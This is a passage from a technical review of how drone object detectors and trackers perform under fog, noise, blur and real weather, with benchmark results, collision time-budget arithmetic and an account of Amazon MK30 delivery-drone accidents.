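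Michaelis and colleagues brought this method from image classification to object detection, with 15 corruptions at five severities. They asked developers not to train on any of the 15, because the benchmark is meant to measure robustness to damage the detector has never seen, and supplied four other corruptions for tuning. If P(c,s) is the average precision under corruption c at severity s, the mean performance under corruption is

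mPC = (1/N_c) Σ_c (1/N_s) Σ_s P(c,s)

where N_c is the number of corruptions and N_s the number of severities. Dividing by the score on clean images gives the relative performance under corruption:

rPC = mPC / P_clean

In the 2019 results, Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its clean score on Pascal VOC, 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects. The low Cityscapes figure is a concern for drones, whose images also contain many small objects. But part of the gap between Pascal VOC and the other two comes from how they are scored. Pascal VOC uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, while the others average over stricter thresholds as well.

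The ratio can make one detector look more robust than another when both lose almost the same number of points. On COCO, Faster R-CNN with a small backbone fell from 36.3 to 18.2, losing 18.1 points, for an rPC of 50%. With a larger backbone, it fell from 41.3 to 23.4, losing 17.9 points, for an rPC of 57%.

Both measures also give every corruption equal weight. A company that never flies in snow but often flies at dusk would do better to weight the scores by the conditions in its own operational design domain.

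### Which corruptions cost the most accuracy?

Arsenos and colleagues built AOT-C from the Airborne Object Tracking dataset, which Amazon Prime Air released in 2021 with about 164 hours of flight video. They applied seven corruptions at four severities and tested eight detectors trained on the clean images, with all aircraft merged into one class. The table shows average precision at an IoU of 0.5, averaged over severities. YOLOv5 kept the largest share of its clean-image score, and DETR kept the smallest.

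| Condition | Mean of eight detectors | YOLOv5 | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.5 | 64.6 | 58.7 |
| Fog | 54.8 | 66.0 | 52.5 |
| Rain | 53.9 | 64.2 | 50.6 |
| Far focus | 44.4 | 58.3 | 38.7 |
| Fewer colour levels | 34.2 | 49.8 | 10.8 |
| Near focus | 31.0 | 44.5 | 22.3 |
| Low light | 29.1 | 49.4 | 22.5 |
| ISO noise | 13.8 | 32.5 | 6.3 |

Sensor noise harmed detection the most by far, followed by the low-light corruption, which also includes noise. Focus errors and a reduced number of colour levels came next. Fog and rain lowered the average detector's score by less than five points.

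Noise was also the most damaging type of corruption in a test by He and colleagues on very different images. They applied 19 corruptions at five severities to the test images of DOTA, an overhead dataset that includes satellite images, and called the result DOTA-C. The 11 detectors they tested kept 27–35% of their scores on clean images under noise, 50–58% under blur and 62–73% under weather.

The weather figure covers widely varying results, though, because the group includes a change in brightness, which did less damage than any other corruption. Under snow, the detectors kept only 33–46% of their scores on clean images. Zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards the scene, produced the lowest absolute scores. No detector scored above 18.1 under it, although ten of the eleven scored between 69 and 77 on clean images.

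Clouds lowered detection scores less than most of the other corruptions did. He and colleagues made a second benchmark, DOTA-Cloudy, by cutting 30 cloud images from ten Landsat 8 satellite scenes and overlaying them on the DOTA images. Detectors kept 79–86% of their clean scores. This result has little relevance to drones, which usually fly below the clouds. The clouds are also at the wrong scale, even for satellite images of cars. One Landsat pixel covers 30 metres of ground, so a cloud several kilometres wide appears only as wide as a single neighbourhood.

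The KFUPM study covers cameras that look for drones rather than cameras mounted on them, but it also compares the effects of rain, noise and motion blur at three levels each. Its best model lost 50.62 mAP points in torrential rain, 52.40 under high noise and 77.0 under high motion blur. Yet the blurred images were on average the closest to the originals by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how closely two images match pixel by pixel. They averaged 35.1 decibels, against 29.6 for the noisy images and 27.6 for the rainy ones. The measure counts every pixel equally and a small drone occupies few of them, so an image still scores well if blur erases the drone but leaves a smooth sky untouched.

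### What does "severity 3" mean?

Rain lowered YOLOv5's score by 0.4 points in AOT-C, while torrential rain lowered the best KFUPM model's score by more than 50. Part of the gap is because the first figure is an average over four severities and the second is for the worst of three. Neither study gives its rain in millimetres per hour, so nobody can tell whether the heaviest rain in AOT-C is as heavy as the drizzle in the KFUPM study. An operator therefore can't use either result to decide whether to fly when the forecast is for 5 millimetres of rain per hour.

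The range of severities is also limited, because Arsenos and colleagues wanted the small aircraft to remain visible at every level. This helps explain why YOLOv5 scored slightly higher in fog than in clear air. A detect-and-avoid system most needs testing in fog that hides the other aircraft until it is close, and AOT-C doesn't include such fog. The paper concludes that adverse weather has little effect on accuracy, but its results support that only for mild weather.

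Fog is the one condition that researchers could easily tie to a measurement. Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which 5% of a beam of light still gets through the air, which is about 3/β, where β is the attenuation coefficient. The three fog levels in Foggy Cityscapes, with β at 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre, correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres.

HazyDet's synthetic fog uses the same equation, with β between 0.02 and 0.16 and clustered around 0.045, but Feng and colleagues don't give the unit. If it is per metre, the typical visibility is about 67 metres, and a car 100 metres away would keep only 1% of its contrast. Detectors would then find few cars from ordinary drone heights, yet several reached an average precision near 60 for cars in these images. The distances in the equation came from a model that estimates depth from a single picture,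 so they may be much shorter than the real ones, in which case 3/β doesn't give the visibility in HazyDet's images.

Tests with synthetic corruptions also usually apply them one at a time. Real rain often comes with a dark sky, a longer exposure and gusts that shake the camera. A detector that copes with each of these separately may fail when they combine.

### Does higher clean accuracy carry over?

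Arsenos and colleagues report a strong correlation between clean and corrupted accuracy, but the relation in the next table is weaker. Each corrupted score in the table is the mean of the detector's seven published scores, because the paper's own averages differ from those means by up to 3.9 points.

| Detector | Clean | Corrupted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 69.3 | 45.7 | 66% |
| CenterNet2 | 66.2 | 36.9 | 56% |
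| YOLOv5 | 64.6 | 52.1 | 81% |
| DiffusionDet | 63.8 | 39.6 | 62% |
| DETR | 58.7 | 29.1 | 50% |
| YOLOv8 | 56.4 | 41.3 | 73% |
| Faster R-CNN | 52.9 | 32.4 | 61% |
| RetinaNet | 35.7 | 21.3 | 60% |

The rank correlation between the detectors' scores on clean and corrupted images is 0.67, and it falls to 0.5 without RetinaNet, which is last on both. DETR beats YOLOv8 by 2 points on clean images but trails it by 12 on corrupted ones, so a buyer who chose between them on clean accuracy would pick the worse one for bad conditions.

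On DOTA-C, accuracy on clean images and accuracy on corrupted images are more closely related, with a rank correlation of about 0.92 among the 11 detectors. Here too, small differences in clean accuracy don't reliably predict which detector will do better on corrupted images. RoI Transformer scores higher than Oriented R-CNN on clean images (76.1 against 75.7) but lower on corrupted ones (39.9 against 40.7).

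The two benchmarks led to different conclusions about which designs are robust. Using AOT-C, Arsenos and colleagues conclude that one-stage YOLO detectors are more robust than multi-stage ones such as Faster R-CNN. Using DOTA-C, He and colleagues found that the number of stages made no clear difference to the share of accuracy a detector kept. Differences in training may explain this. Each AOT-C detector was trained with the recipe from its own paper, and YOLO recipes usually include many random changes to the training images. The DOTA-C detectors were trained on similar schedules, and nearly all used the same backbone, so that comparison is better evidence about design.

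The choice of backbone made a large difference. When He and colleagues replaced RoI Transformer's ResNet50 backbone with ConvNeXt-T, a newer network of similar size, the detector's clean score fell from 76.1 to 75.0 but its corrupted score rose from 39.9 to 47.8. Making the old backbone deeper didn't help. ResNet152, which has more than twice the parameters of ResNet50, scored 39.5 on corrupted images. Michaelis and colleagues also found that better backbones improved corrupted scores by about as much as clean ones, while detectors with more elaborate heads still kept only about half their clean score on corrupted images. The head's only input is the features from the backbone, so a better head can recover little if noise has already spoiled them.

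ReDet, the detector that did best on both DOTA benchmarks, uses a backbone whose features rotate with the object, a design that He and colleagues credit for its robustness. But ReDet was the only detector in the main comparison with a different backbone, so the test can't separate the effect of this design from that of other differences between the backbones.

### Real haze, snow and night

HazyDet contains 11,000 drone images with synthetic haze and 600 taken in real fog over cities, countryside and coast. Faster R-CNN trained only on clear drone images scored an mAP of 39.5 on the synthetic test set and 21.5 on the real one. The paper doesn't give this detector's score on clear images, so how much haze itself lowered the score is unknown. After training on synthetic haze and then on 400 of the real images, Faster R-CNN scored 48.7 on the synthetic test set and 33.4 on the real one. So at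 least 9 of the points that the first detector lost on the synthetic set were due to its unfamiliarity with hazy images, not to information missing from them.

Most of the drop in score from synthetic to real fog comes from two rare classes, trucks and buses. For cars, the haze-trained Faster R-CNN scored 54.2 in real fog and 56.3 in synthetic haze. For trucks it scored 12.5 and 30.5, and for buses 33.5 and 59.3. The real test set has 5,222 cars, 142 trucks and 179 buses, but mAP weights the three classes equally. The detector had seen few trucks and buses in real fog, so the drop may reflect the shortage of examples more than any greater difficulty of real fog.

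ATR-UMOD, the drone benchmark from Chen and colleagues with paired colour and infrared images, labels each pair by weather. The YOLOrs detector, which uses both images, scored 69.6 under cloud, 57.1 in sun, 50.1 in snow, 35.4 at night and 33.2 in fog. Its accuracy at night was about half that under cloud, even though infrared cameras record heat and don't need daylight. Chen and colleagues' own detector, which adjusts the weight given to each camera to suit the conditions, scored higher at night (41.3) but slightly lower in fog (32.6).

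These scores don't isolate the effect of weather, because each group of images shows different places and objects. Sunny images scored 12 points lower than cloudy ones, but sunlight probably explains little of that gap, although hard shadows may have contributed. Chen and colleagues also merged some groups because they were so small, and they give no separate score for rain, although the dataset includes it. They suggest that their detector did poorly in fog because the fog images vary in density and visibility. A single "foggy" label covers both light haze and fog that hides the ground.

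Arsenos and colleagues tested their detectors on 10,641 images from real flights with two drones, a DJI Mavic and a larger custom aircraft with a GoPro camera. The flights included cloud, light rain and varied lighting, and the intruding aircraft changed speed, direction and height without warning. YOLOv5 scored 37.3 on these images, against 64.6 on the clean AOT images, and reached 48.6 after further training on synthetically corrupted images. The same training improved all eight detectors on the real-flight images, by 0.8 to 11.3 points (4.8 on average). Their scores on clean AOT images changed by between −2.9 and +1.0.

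The gain is evidence that corrupted training images can help on real flights, but it doesn't show that the detectors became better at handling rain or noise. The flights also involved new cameras, places and aircraft, and the paper reports no control in which the detectors were trained for just as long on additional clean images.

Training on corrupted images produced much larger gains in *Impact of Adverse Weather and Image Distortions on Vision-Based UAV Detection*. YOLOv5 gained 35.4 mAP points in severe rain, 39.3 under severe noise and 44.9 under severe motion blur. However, the training and test images contained the same three kinds of synthetic damage, so the detector could learn what the simulated rain looked like. The study has no images of drones in real rain, so it does not show whether the detector would also improve there.

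## When does a missed detection become an accident?

A drone films the same object many times, so a miss in one frame usually does no harm if the detector finds the object in the next. Misses become dangerous when they continue for longer than the tracker can bridge and too little time remains to stop or turn. Even then, a map, a second sensor or a person may prevent a collision. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has had several public accidents in which these other defences mattered as much as detection. None of the official findings on these accidents names a learned image detector as the cause.

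### How trackers bridge gaps and lose targets

A tracker that links detections stores a position, a velocity and an identity for each object. For each new frame, it predicts where the objects should be, usually with a Kalman filter, which weighs predictions against measurements by how uncertain each is. It then pairs the predicted boxes with the detector's boxes and uses each pair to correct the stored position and velocity. If an object has no matching box, the tracker updates the object's position using its last estimated velocity, and deletes the object after a set number of frames without a match. Many trackers report a new object only after several matches, so that a single false box doesn't make the drone swerve.

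A person walking at 1.4 metres per second, filmed from 100 metres with a focal length of 2000 pixels, moves 28 pixels per second in the image. During a half-second gap in detections they move 14 pixels, more than the width of their 10-pixel box. A tracker that matches new detections only against the old position would find no overlap when detections resumed. A tracker that predicts the movement will find the person again if they kept walking, but its prediction will be 14 pixels off if they stopped at the start of the gap and 28 pixels off if they turned back then.

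The camera's own motion can be much larger. The rotation of 10 degrees per second in the earlier blur example shifts the whole image by about 175 pixels in half a second. Trackers on drones therefore often estimate the camera's movement, from a gyroscope or by aligning the background of successive frames, and subtract it before matching boxes.

A tracker can search a wider area after a long gap, but in a crowd that area contains other people. If two people cross paths while the detector misses both, the tracker may swap their identities when the detector finds them again. The swap doesn't affect a count of people, but it can make a drone follow the wrong person. If the tracker drops a person too early, that person gets a new identity when detected again, and the count rises by one. Engineers have to choose how many missed frames to allow before the tracker drops an object, and a high limit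 also keeps predicted boxes for objects that have left.

Other trackers don't need a detector after the start. An operator marks the target, such as a car, in one frame, and in each later frame a neural network searches the area around the target's last position for the best match to that image. Because each search starts from the previous box, small errors can accumulate until the box slides onto a similar car or a patch of road, which is called drift. Trackers that update their stored picture of the target can make drift permanent by replacing the picture of the car with one of the road. Many trackers of this kind return their best match in every frame, so the flight controller keeps receiving a box after the target has gone.

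### UAV-C: trackers in damaged video

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions*, tested 12 trackers that search for a given target. They took 193 drone videos from two existing datasets and applied 18 synthetic corruptions, each at three severities. Five of the corruptions imitate weather, five imitate sensor faults and four imitate blur. The other four combine rain, defocus and noise. The benchmark, UAV-C, has 9,843 corrupted videos with more than 3.1 million frames. Each tracker received the target's true box in the first frame and ran to the end of the video without correction.

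The main score, called success, is the share of frames in which the overlap (IoU) between the tracker's box and the true one exceeds a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1. The study also gives precision, which in tracking usually means the share of frames in which the centres of the two boxes are close together, and is a different measure from a detector's precision. The table shows how much of their clean scores the 12 trackers lost on average.

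| Corruption | Success lost | Precision lost |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 68.0% | 72.9% |
| Rain, defocus and Gaussian noise | 51.3% | 47.9% |
| Rain and Gaussian noise | 39.1% | 35.9% |
| Defocus and Gaussian noise | 36.3% | 32.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 20.3% | 17.2% |
| Rain and defocus | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| Fog | 18.4% | 16.1% |
| Motion blur | 18.2% | 9.2% |
| Defocus | 13.8% | 9.4% |
| Snow | 12.2% | 9.9% |
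| Rain | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The remaining seven corruptions reduced success by between 7.9% and 18.5%.

The combined corruptions did more harm than expected from the results for single ones. Trackers kept 96.7% of their success in rain and 79.7% under Gaussian noise. If these effects multiplied, trackers would lose 23% of their success with both corruptions, but they lost 39%. With defocus added, the expected loss by the same calculation was 34%, and the measured loss was 51%. This comparison is valid only if the combined corruptions used the same severities as the single ones, which the paper doesn't state.

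Motion blur reduced success twice as much as precision, which suggests that the trackers mostly stayed near the target but fitted their boxes badly. This could be tolerable for a drone that steers towards the centre of the box, but not for one that uses the size of the box to judge its distance from a car. With all three kinds of damage combined, the two losses were nearly equal, as they would be if the trackers had lost the target.

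The result for zoom blur may be partly an artefact. Zoom blur blends enlarged copies of a frame, and enlarging a frame by 10% moves an object that is 400 pixels from the centre another 40 pixels outwards. If the true boxes weren't moved to match, a tracker that follows the object will score badly. The paper doesn't say whether they were. Zoom blur was the only corruption that reduced precision more than success, and it brought all 12 trackers down to success scores between 14.4 and 22.9, whatever their clean scores. Both results are consistent with misplaced boxes, but a corruption that defeats every tracker could also produce them.

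Liu and colleagues conclude that Transformer networks help trackers resist corruption, and they single out OSTrack, a pure Transformer whose success fell from 69.3 to 56.0. But ToMP lost slightly less in relative terms (18.1% against 18.4%), and two older trackers without Transformers lost only about 19%. The losses differ more clearly between general trackers and those designed for drones. The seven general trackers lost 18–21% of their success, while four of the five drone trackers lost 23–29%. In fog, the drone tracker SiamAPN++ fell from 57.9 to 37.3, while TransT, a general tracker, fell from 65.5 to 59.7. The difference may arise because designers of drone trackers often choose small networks that run fast on board. In the tests described earlier, a detector's backbone also had a large effect on its robustness.

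A success score doesn't show when a tracker failed. A tracker that followed a car perfectly for half of a video and then lost it could score 50, and so could one that kept a loose box on the car throughout. Nobody restarts the tracker after a loss, so if it never recovers, a loss in the first second lowers the score far more than one in the last second. UAV-C also applies each corruption from the first frame to the last, so it doesn't test what happens when a drone flies from clear air into fog.

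### Why misses in a row matter

Suppose a detector misses an aircraft in 20% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses five frames in a row is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. Now suppose that the overall miss rate is still 20%, but a miss follows another miss 90% of the time and a successful detection only 2.5% of the time. The probability of five misses in a row becomes 0.2 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.13, which is 410 times as high.

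At ten frames a second, the two detectors compare as follows.

| | Independent misses | 90% of misses followed by another |
|---|---|---|
| Missed frames per minute | 120 | 120 |
| Separate gaps per minute | 96 | 12 |
| Average length of a gap | 1.25 frames | 10 frames |
| Gaps of at least 5 frames | one every 6.5 minutes | 8 a minute |
| Gaps of at least 30 frames | practically never | one every 1.8 minutes |

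Both detectors have the same recall, so they would score the same in an evaluation on single images. A tracker that tolerates four missed frames would cover nearly every gap if the detector's misses were independent, but with the other detector it would lose the aircraft eight times a minute. The 90% figure is invented, and real gaps won't follow such a simple rule. A developer can measure them by running the detector on continuous video and recording each gap's length. Because misses are correlated between frames, a thousand frames from one flight are also weaker evidence than a thousand from separate flights.

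A faster camera helps little if the cause of the misses lasts for a fixed time. If a patch of cloud hides the aircraft for one second, a camera running at ten frames a second misses it for ten frames. Doubling the frame rate makes the gap 20 frames long, but the drone still receives no detection for a second.

Long gaps in detection are especially likely when two aircraft are about to collide. If both fly straight at constant speed on a collision course, each stays in the same direction as seen from the other. The approaching aircraft therefore barely moves in the image, apart from camera shake, and stays in front of the same distant cloud or hillside. An aircraft that will pass at a safe distance moves across the background and may soon stand out against clear sky.

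The image of an approaching aircraft also grows slowly at first. Seen head-on at 700 metres with a focal length of 2000 pixels, an aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan and a fuselage 1.5 metres high is 29 pixels wide but only about 4 pixels high at the fuselage. Its image doubles in size only when the range has halved to 350 metres.

### The time budget

An aircraft detected at 700 metres and closing at 60 metres per second (about 117 knots) arrives in 11.7 seconds. The drone can't use all of that time to manoeuvre. If the camera and computer take 0.32 seconds, as in the FlyPose flight test, and the tracker needs ten frames to confirm the aircraft, 1.3 seconds pass before the drone begins to turn.

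If the drone accelerates sideways at a m/s², it needs √(2s/a) seconds to move s metres. To get 50 metres off the other aircraft's path at 2 m/s² takes 7.1 seconds. That leaves 3.3 seconds to spare:

11.7 − 0.3 − 1.0 − 7.1 = 3.3

At ten frames a second, 33 consecutive missed frames use up this reserve. The two detectors have the same miss rate, but the chance of missing every frame in a given stretch of 33 is 0.2 × 0.9³², or about 0.7%, for the detector with correlated misses, and around 1 in 10²³ for the one with independent misses. The detector with correlated misses would therefore fail this way in roughly one encounter in 150.

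Even a detector that never misses an aircraft within 700 metres can leave too little time for the manoeuvre. If the drone itself flies towards the aircraft at 30 metres per second, the closing speed rises to 90 metres per second and the time available falls to 7.8 seconds, but the delay and the manoeuvre together need 8.4 seconds. The drone would have to detect the aircraft at 755 metres, slow down, or accept a smaller separation.

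These figures are illustrative. The calculation changes if the obstacle doesn't move, because all of the closing speed then comes from the drone, which can gain time by slowing down. The drone can also carry a map that shows the obstacle, if someone has recorded it.

### The MK30 and false altitude readings

The MK30, a six-propeller drone that takes off vertically and then flies on wings, began commercial deliveries in November 2024. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* gives its maximum load as 5 pounds (2.3 kg), its top cruising speed as 73 mph and its service radius as about 7.5 miles. The drone drops packages from about 13 feet (4 metres). Two US agencies deal with its accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates causes, and the aviation regulator, the FAA, can also require changes.

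On 16 December 2024 two MK30 drones crashed at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Bloomberg, in Claims Journal, 2025) reports that the first was at 217 feet (66 metres), on its way to land, when it cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later the second did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). An unpowered fall from either height takes less than four seconds. According to NTSB documents that Bloomberg reviewed, faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, had led the software to treat the drones as already landed.

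The NTSB's probable cause for one of the crashes, as copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update" that led to a loss of engine power. It doesn't mention rain. Bloomberg reported light rain and, citing the NTSB, said the update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain. FLYING reported that the final NTSB report recorded no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's copy lists "VMC" (visual meteorological conditions), a term that concerns visibility and distance from cloud and so doesn't exclude a light shower. The accounts agree that the altitude reading was wrong after a software update, but differ over whether the weather triggered the error.

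Bloomberg also reported, citing three unnamed people, that Amazon had removed a backup used on the earlier MK27. This was a pair of "squat switches", metal prongs that the ground pushes in on landing. One of the people said the MK27's software accepted a landing only if two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading alone would not have cut the power, because both switches would have shown that the drone was still in the air. Amazon called the reporting misleading. A spokesperson said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that it was irresponsible to assume the old ones would have prevented an accident.

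These were perception failures because the software represented the drone's surroundings incorrectly, but no image detector was reported to be involved. They resemble a false detection of a safe landing site because in both cases the flight computer acts on a wrong reading that nobody checks. Two aircraft with the same software failed within four minutes of each other, so a backup with the same lidar and software might have given the same wrong reading.

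Dust is a separate problem, known mainly from Amazon's own statements. Amazon paused deliveries in January 2025. FLYING reports that it did so because it was concerned that dust was interfering with the drones' altitude sensors, a problem it had noticed after flying in the Arizona desert. Amazon wrote that dust could produce inaccurate altitude data in "extremely rare cases", and said that the December crashes were not the "primary reason" for the pause. The FAA approved changes to the altitude system on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April. Neither agency has publicly linked an MK30 crash to dust, but the problem is a clear case of distribution shift outside image recognition, because a change of place exposed a weakness in a sensor.

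### The cart test

The accident that most resembles one caused by a missed obstacle happened during a test at Pendleton on 21 February 2025. NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025) describes a trial of the "Safe Contingent Land" function, which lands the MK30 early when something goes wrong. Amazon's staff had placed a cart in the delivery area. While the MK30 hovered there, an employee flew another drone above it. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to get away from it and hit the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then climbed again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed.

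The NTSB gave the probable cause as the aircraft's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. Amazon reported no mechanical failure before the accident. Neither statement shows whether the MK30's perception system missed the cart, detected it too late, or detected it correctly while the flight software gave priority to the drone above. An image detector would be at fault only in the first two cases. The unplanned climb afterwards also suggests a problem in the control software, because the NTSB's description of the test does not explain why a drone on the ground would take off again.

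The test shows that an avoidance manoeuvre can use up the clearance from another obstacle. A drone hovering near the ground has little room below it, so moving down to avoid one hazard leaves very little time to avoid the ground. A test of the detector alone, with one object in view at a time, would not reveal this.

Two MK30s also collided during the earlier tests, at Pendleton in September 2024. FLYING reports that the collision happened during trials with an engine out, but gives no cause.

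### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart, but nobody was hurt. Bad weather is an unlikely explanation, because the NTSB file, as copied by the unofficial index NTSB Reports in *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), lists daylight, calm wind and visibility of 10 miles.

Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the area from rooftops each morning and again around midday. That day they made the morning scan at about 06:58 and found no obstruction. The crane operator told investigators that the crane went up between 07:30 and 08:00. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* notes that this was after the morning scan. The drones' planned route was at about 200 feet (61 metres), and the crane reached an estimated 197 feet.

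The first drone's data end at 09:49:03, about 150 feet (46 metres) west of the crane, as it flew east at its planned height. According to the separate file in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), the second drone left the delivery centre more than seven minutes later, at 09:56:25, and also turned east. At 09:58:04 it began to drop, falling from about 200 feet to about 60 feet in four seconds before contact was lost 160 feet east of the crane. FLYING notes that it is unclear whether this descent came before the impact. Since the drone was flying east and its last position was beyond the crane, it had probably already hit the boom and was falling.

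The crane operator estimated that both drones struck at between 150 and 165 feet, but the drones' own data put them near 200 feet until the first recording ended and the second drone began to drop. The difference could come from a rough estimate made from the ground or from an altitude error, and the published record isn't enough to determine the cause.

After an internal review, an Amazon spokesperson said the company was confident "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them" (Fox Business, *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*). Amazon nevertheless added more visual inspections to look for moving obstructions such as cranes. The NTSB had not confirmed Amazon's view in either file. Both files have the status "Factual report" and give no probable cause.

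The crane counts as a missed detection only if the MK30 is supposed to detect such obstacles in cruise. FLYING describes a perception system that scans for a clear spot during an emergency landing. Head Topics' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Michigan garage after dropping off shampoo*, an aggregator's rewrite of other reports, attributes to Amazon a broader claim that the system detects and avoids obstacles, including clotheslines missing from satellite images. If the system was meant to detect a crane ahead of the drone at 200 feet, it failed twice in clear air. If it wasn't, Amazon was relying on rooftop scans about five hours apart to keep the route clear, and the crane went up between scans. Amazon's decision to add inspections is consistent with the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

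A late detection would not have helped much. At 67 mph, the speed Bloomberg gave for the MK30, the last 46 metres take about 1.5 seconds. Accelerating sideways at the 2 m/s² used above, a drone moves only 2.3 metres to the side in that time.

The second strike shows that failures can be correlated across whole flights. After the crane went up, every drone on the same route at the same height faced the same obstacle with the same software. If flights were independent and one in 100,000 hit an obstacle, two consecutive flights would both do so only once in ten billion pairs. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a "systemic problem". The most obvious missing defence was a rule to stop launches on a route after losing a drone there. The NTSB's files don't show whether Amazon's staff knew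 about the first crash when the second drone took off.

### Cables and buildings

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 climbed into an overhead internet cable after a delivery in Waco, Texas. In a statement quoted in The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*, the FAA confirmed only that the drone "struck a wire line" and that the agency was investigating. In video that CNBC reviewed, a propeller caught in the line, the motors shut down, and the drone came down under control. Amazon said that "this was not a crash" and that the drone had made a safe contingent landing as designed. Amazon reported the strike to the FAA, according to Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* (2025). The NTSB decided not to investigate, so it will not publish a probable cause.

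Amazon's account of the landing may be correct, but it covers only what happened after the drone hit the cable. A working fallback can let a drone land harmlessly after a collision, but that doesn't explain why this drone climbed into the cable.

In February 2026 an Amazon MK30 drone crashed into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. A resident who filmed it told reporters that the drone had moved slowly towards the building before fragments fell. Ryan, in *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*, reports minimal damage and no fire. Amazon said it was investigating the cause. The resident's description would fit a failure to detect the wall, a positioning error or a control fault equally well.

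On 20 November 2026 another MK30 hit a cable while climbing, in Huntington Woods, Michigan. The customer told a television station that the drone was under a wire and rose into it. It lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's garage. The FAA's preliminary report, quoted in Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*, lists a fibre cable, the garage and entanglement in power lines. The electricity company DTE, cited in CBS News' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods home*, said the drone became entangled in an electric line. Amazon said that the drone had "landed on a resident's garage", that nobody was injured and that such incidents were extremely rare.

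Cables are hard for a camera to detect. With a focal length of 2000 pixels, a cable 10 millimetres thick appears 4 pixels wide at 5 metres, and less than 1 pixel wide if software then shrinks the frame from 3840 to 640 pixels across. Detectors that return boxes are also poorly suited to finding cables, because the box around a cable that crosses the image diagonally covers the whole frame and barely narrows down where the cable is. Other methods label individual pixels or measure depth. Amazon has not said in its public statements on these accidents which method the MK30 uses.

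The climb also leaves little time. If a cable hangs 2 metres above a hovering drone that rises at 2 metres per second, the drone reaches it in one second, and only a sensor that covers the space overhead can detect it. In the cart test the MK30 detected a drone above it, so it had some way to sense upward. But a drone is much bulkier than a cable, so this is little evidence that the MK30 could detect a cable there. Both drones had descended from cruising height before their deliveries, so they had passed the height of the cable once without hitting it. They may have avoided it on the way down or cleared it by chance.

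Amazon said it was flying nearly 6,000 deliveries a day at the time of the Michigan crash. At that volume, one cable strike per 100,000 deliveries would mean a strike about every 17 days. According to Mint, the NTSB had not yet decided whether to investigate the crash, while Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* describes both agencies as investigating. To blame the detector, investigators would need the drone's sensor data and detection logs from the seconds before it began to climb.

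## Can training, extra sensors or image restoration make detection robust?

The easiest way to prepare a detector for fog is to train it on foggy images. Software adds fog to clear images using the scattering equation given earlier, I = Jt + A(1 − t), and the detector trains on both the clear and foggy versions. This adds no weight to the drone and doesn't slow the detector, but it can lower accuracy in clear weather.

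*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) measured the gain and the loss from training on foggy frames, for ground cameras that look for drones. The study trained YOLOv5m on clear video frames only, and then again on an equal mix of clear and foggy frames. The table shows mAP@0.5:0.95 on separate videos, averaged over three training runs, for six of the ten fog levels.

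| Fog density (β) | Trained on clear frames | Trained on clear and foggy frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| 0.05 | 37.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.07 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| 0.09 | 8.8 | 40.8 |
| 0.10 | 6.6 | 36.5 |
| 0.12 | 3.8 | 24.3 |
| 0.14 | 2.2 | 9.3 |

With fog training, the detector scored about the same at a fog density of 0.10 as the clear-trained detector did at 0.05. Fog training lowered the score in clear weather by 5.2 points, or 9.1%. Much of that drop came from looser boxes, because at an IoU threshold of 0.5 the score fell by only 1.8 points. But the share of wrong boxes also rose from 2.9% to 5.4%, and the share of missed drones from 8.1% to 10.4%. An operator who rarely sees fog could store both sets of weights and load the fog-trained set only when visibility is poor.

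The fog in this test is not physically realistic. The videos have no depth data, so the software treats the centre of each frame as the farthest point and thins the fog towards the corners. In a frame 1920 pixels wide, 11% of the light from an object at the centre gets through at the lowest density, and 0.2% at the highest. At the highest density, a black drone at the centre would differ from a white sky by about half a brightness step in an 8-bit image, so no training could recover it. Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy is lost in light to moderate fog, but even their lowest density removes 89% of the contrast at the centre, which is not light fog. They also trained and tested on the same ten densities, so the gain may not carry over to real fog.

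### Generated views

Adding synthetic fog to an image does not change where the camera is or what the objects are doing. Zhou and colleagues varied both with video diffusion models, which generate short clips from a single picture. They took five random crops from each VisDrone training image, generated a clip from each crop and kept eight frames per clip. The segmentation model SAM 2 then tracked each labelled object through the clip and drew a new box around it in every frame.

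Training with eight generated frames per original image raised a detector's mAP@0.5:0.95 on VisDrone from 28.5 to 31.2, and using all 40 frames per image raised it to 31.3. The gain was larger on Semantic Drone, an overhead-image dataset with only 200 training images, where the score rose from 51.8 to 57.7. In tests on ordinary photographs, the gain shrank as the number of real training images grew.

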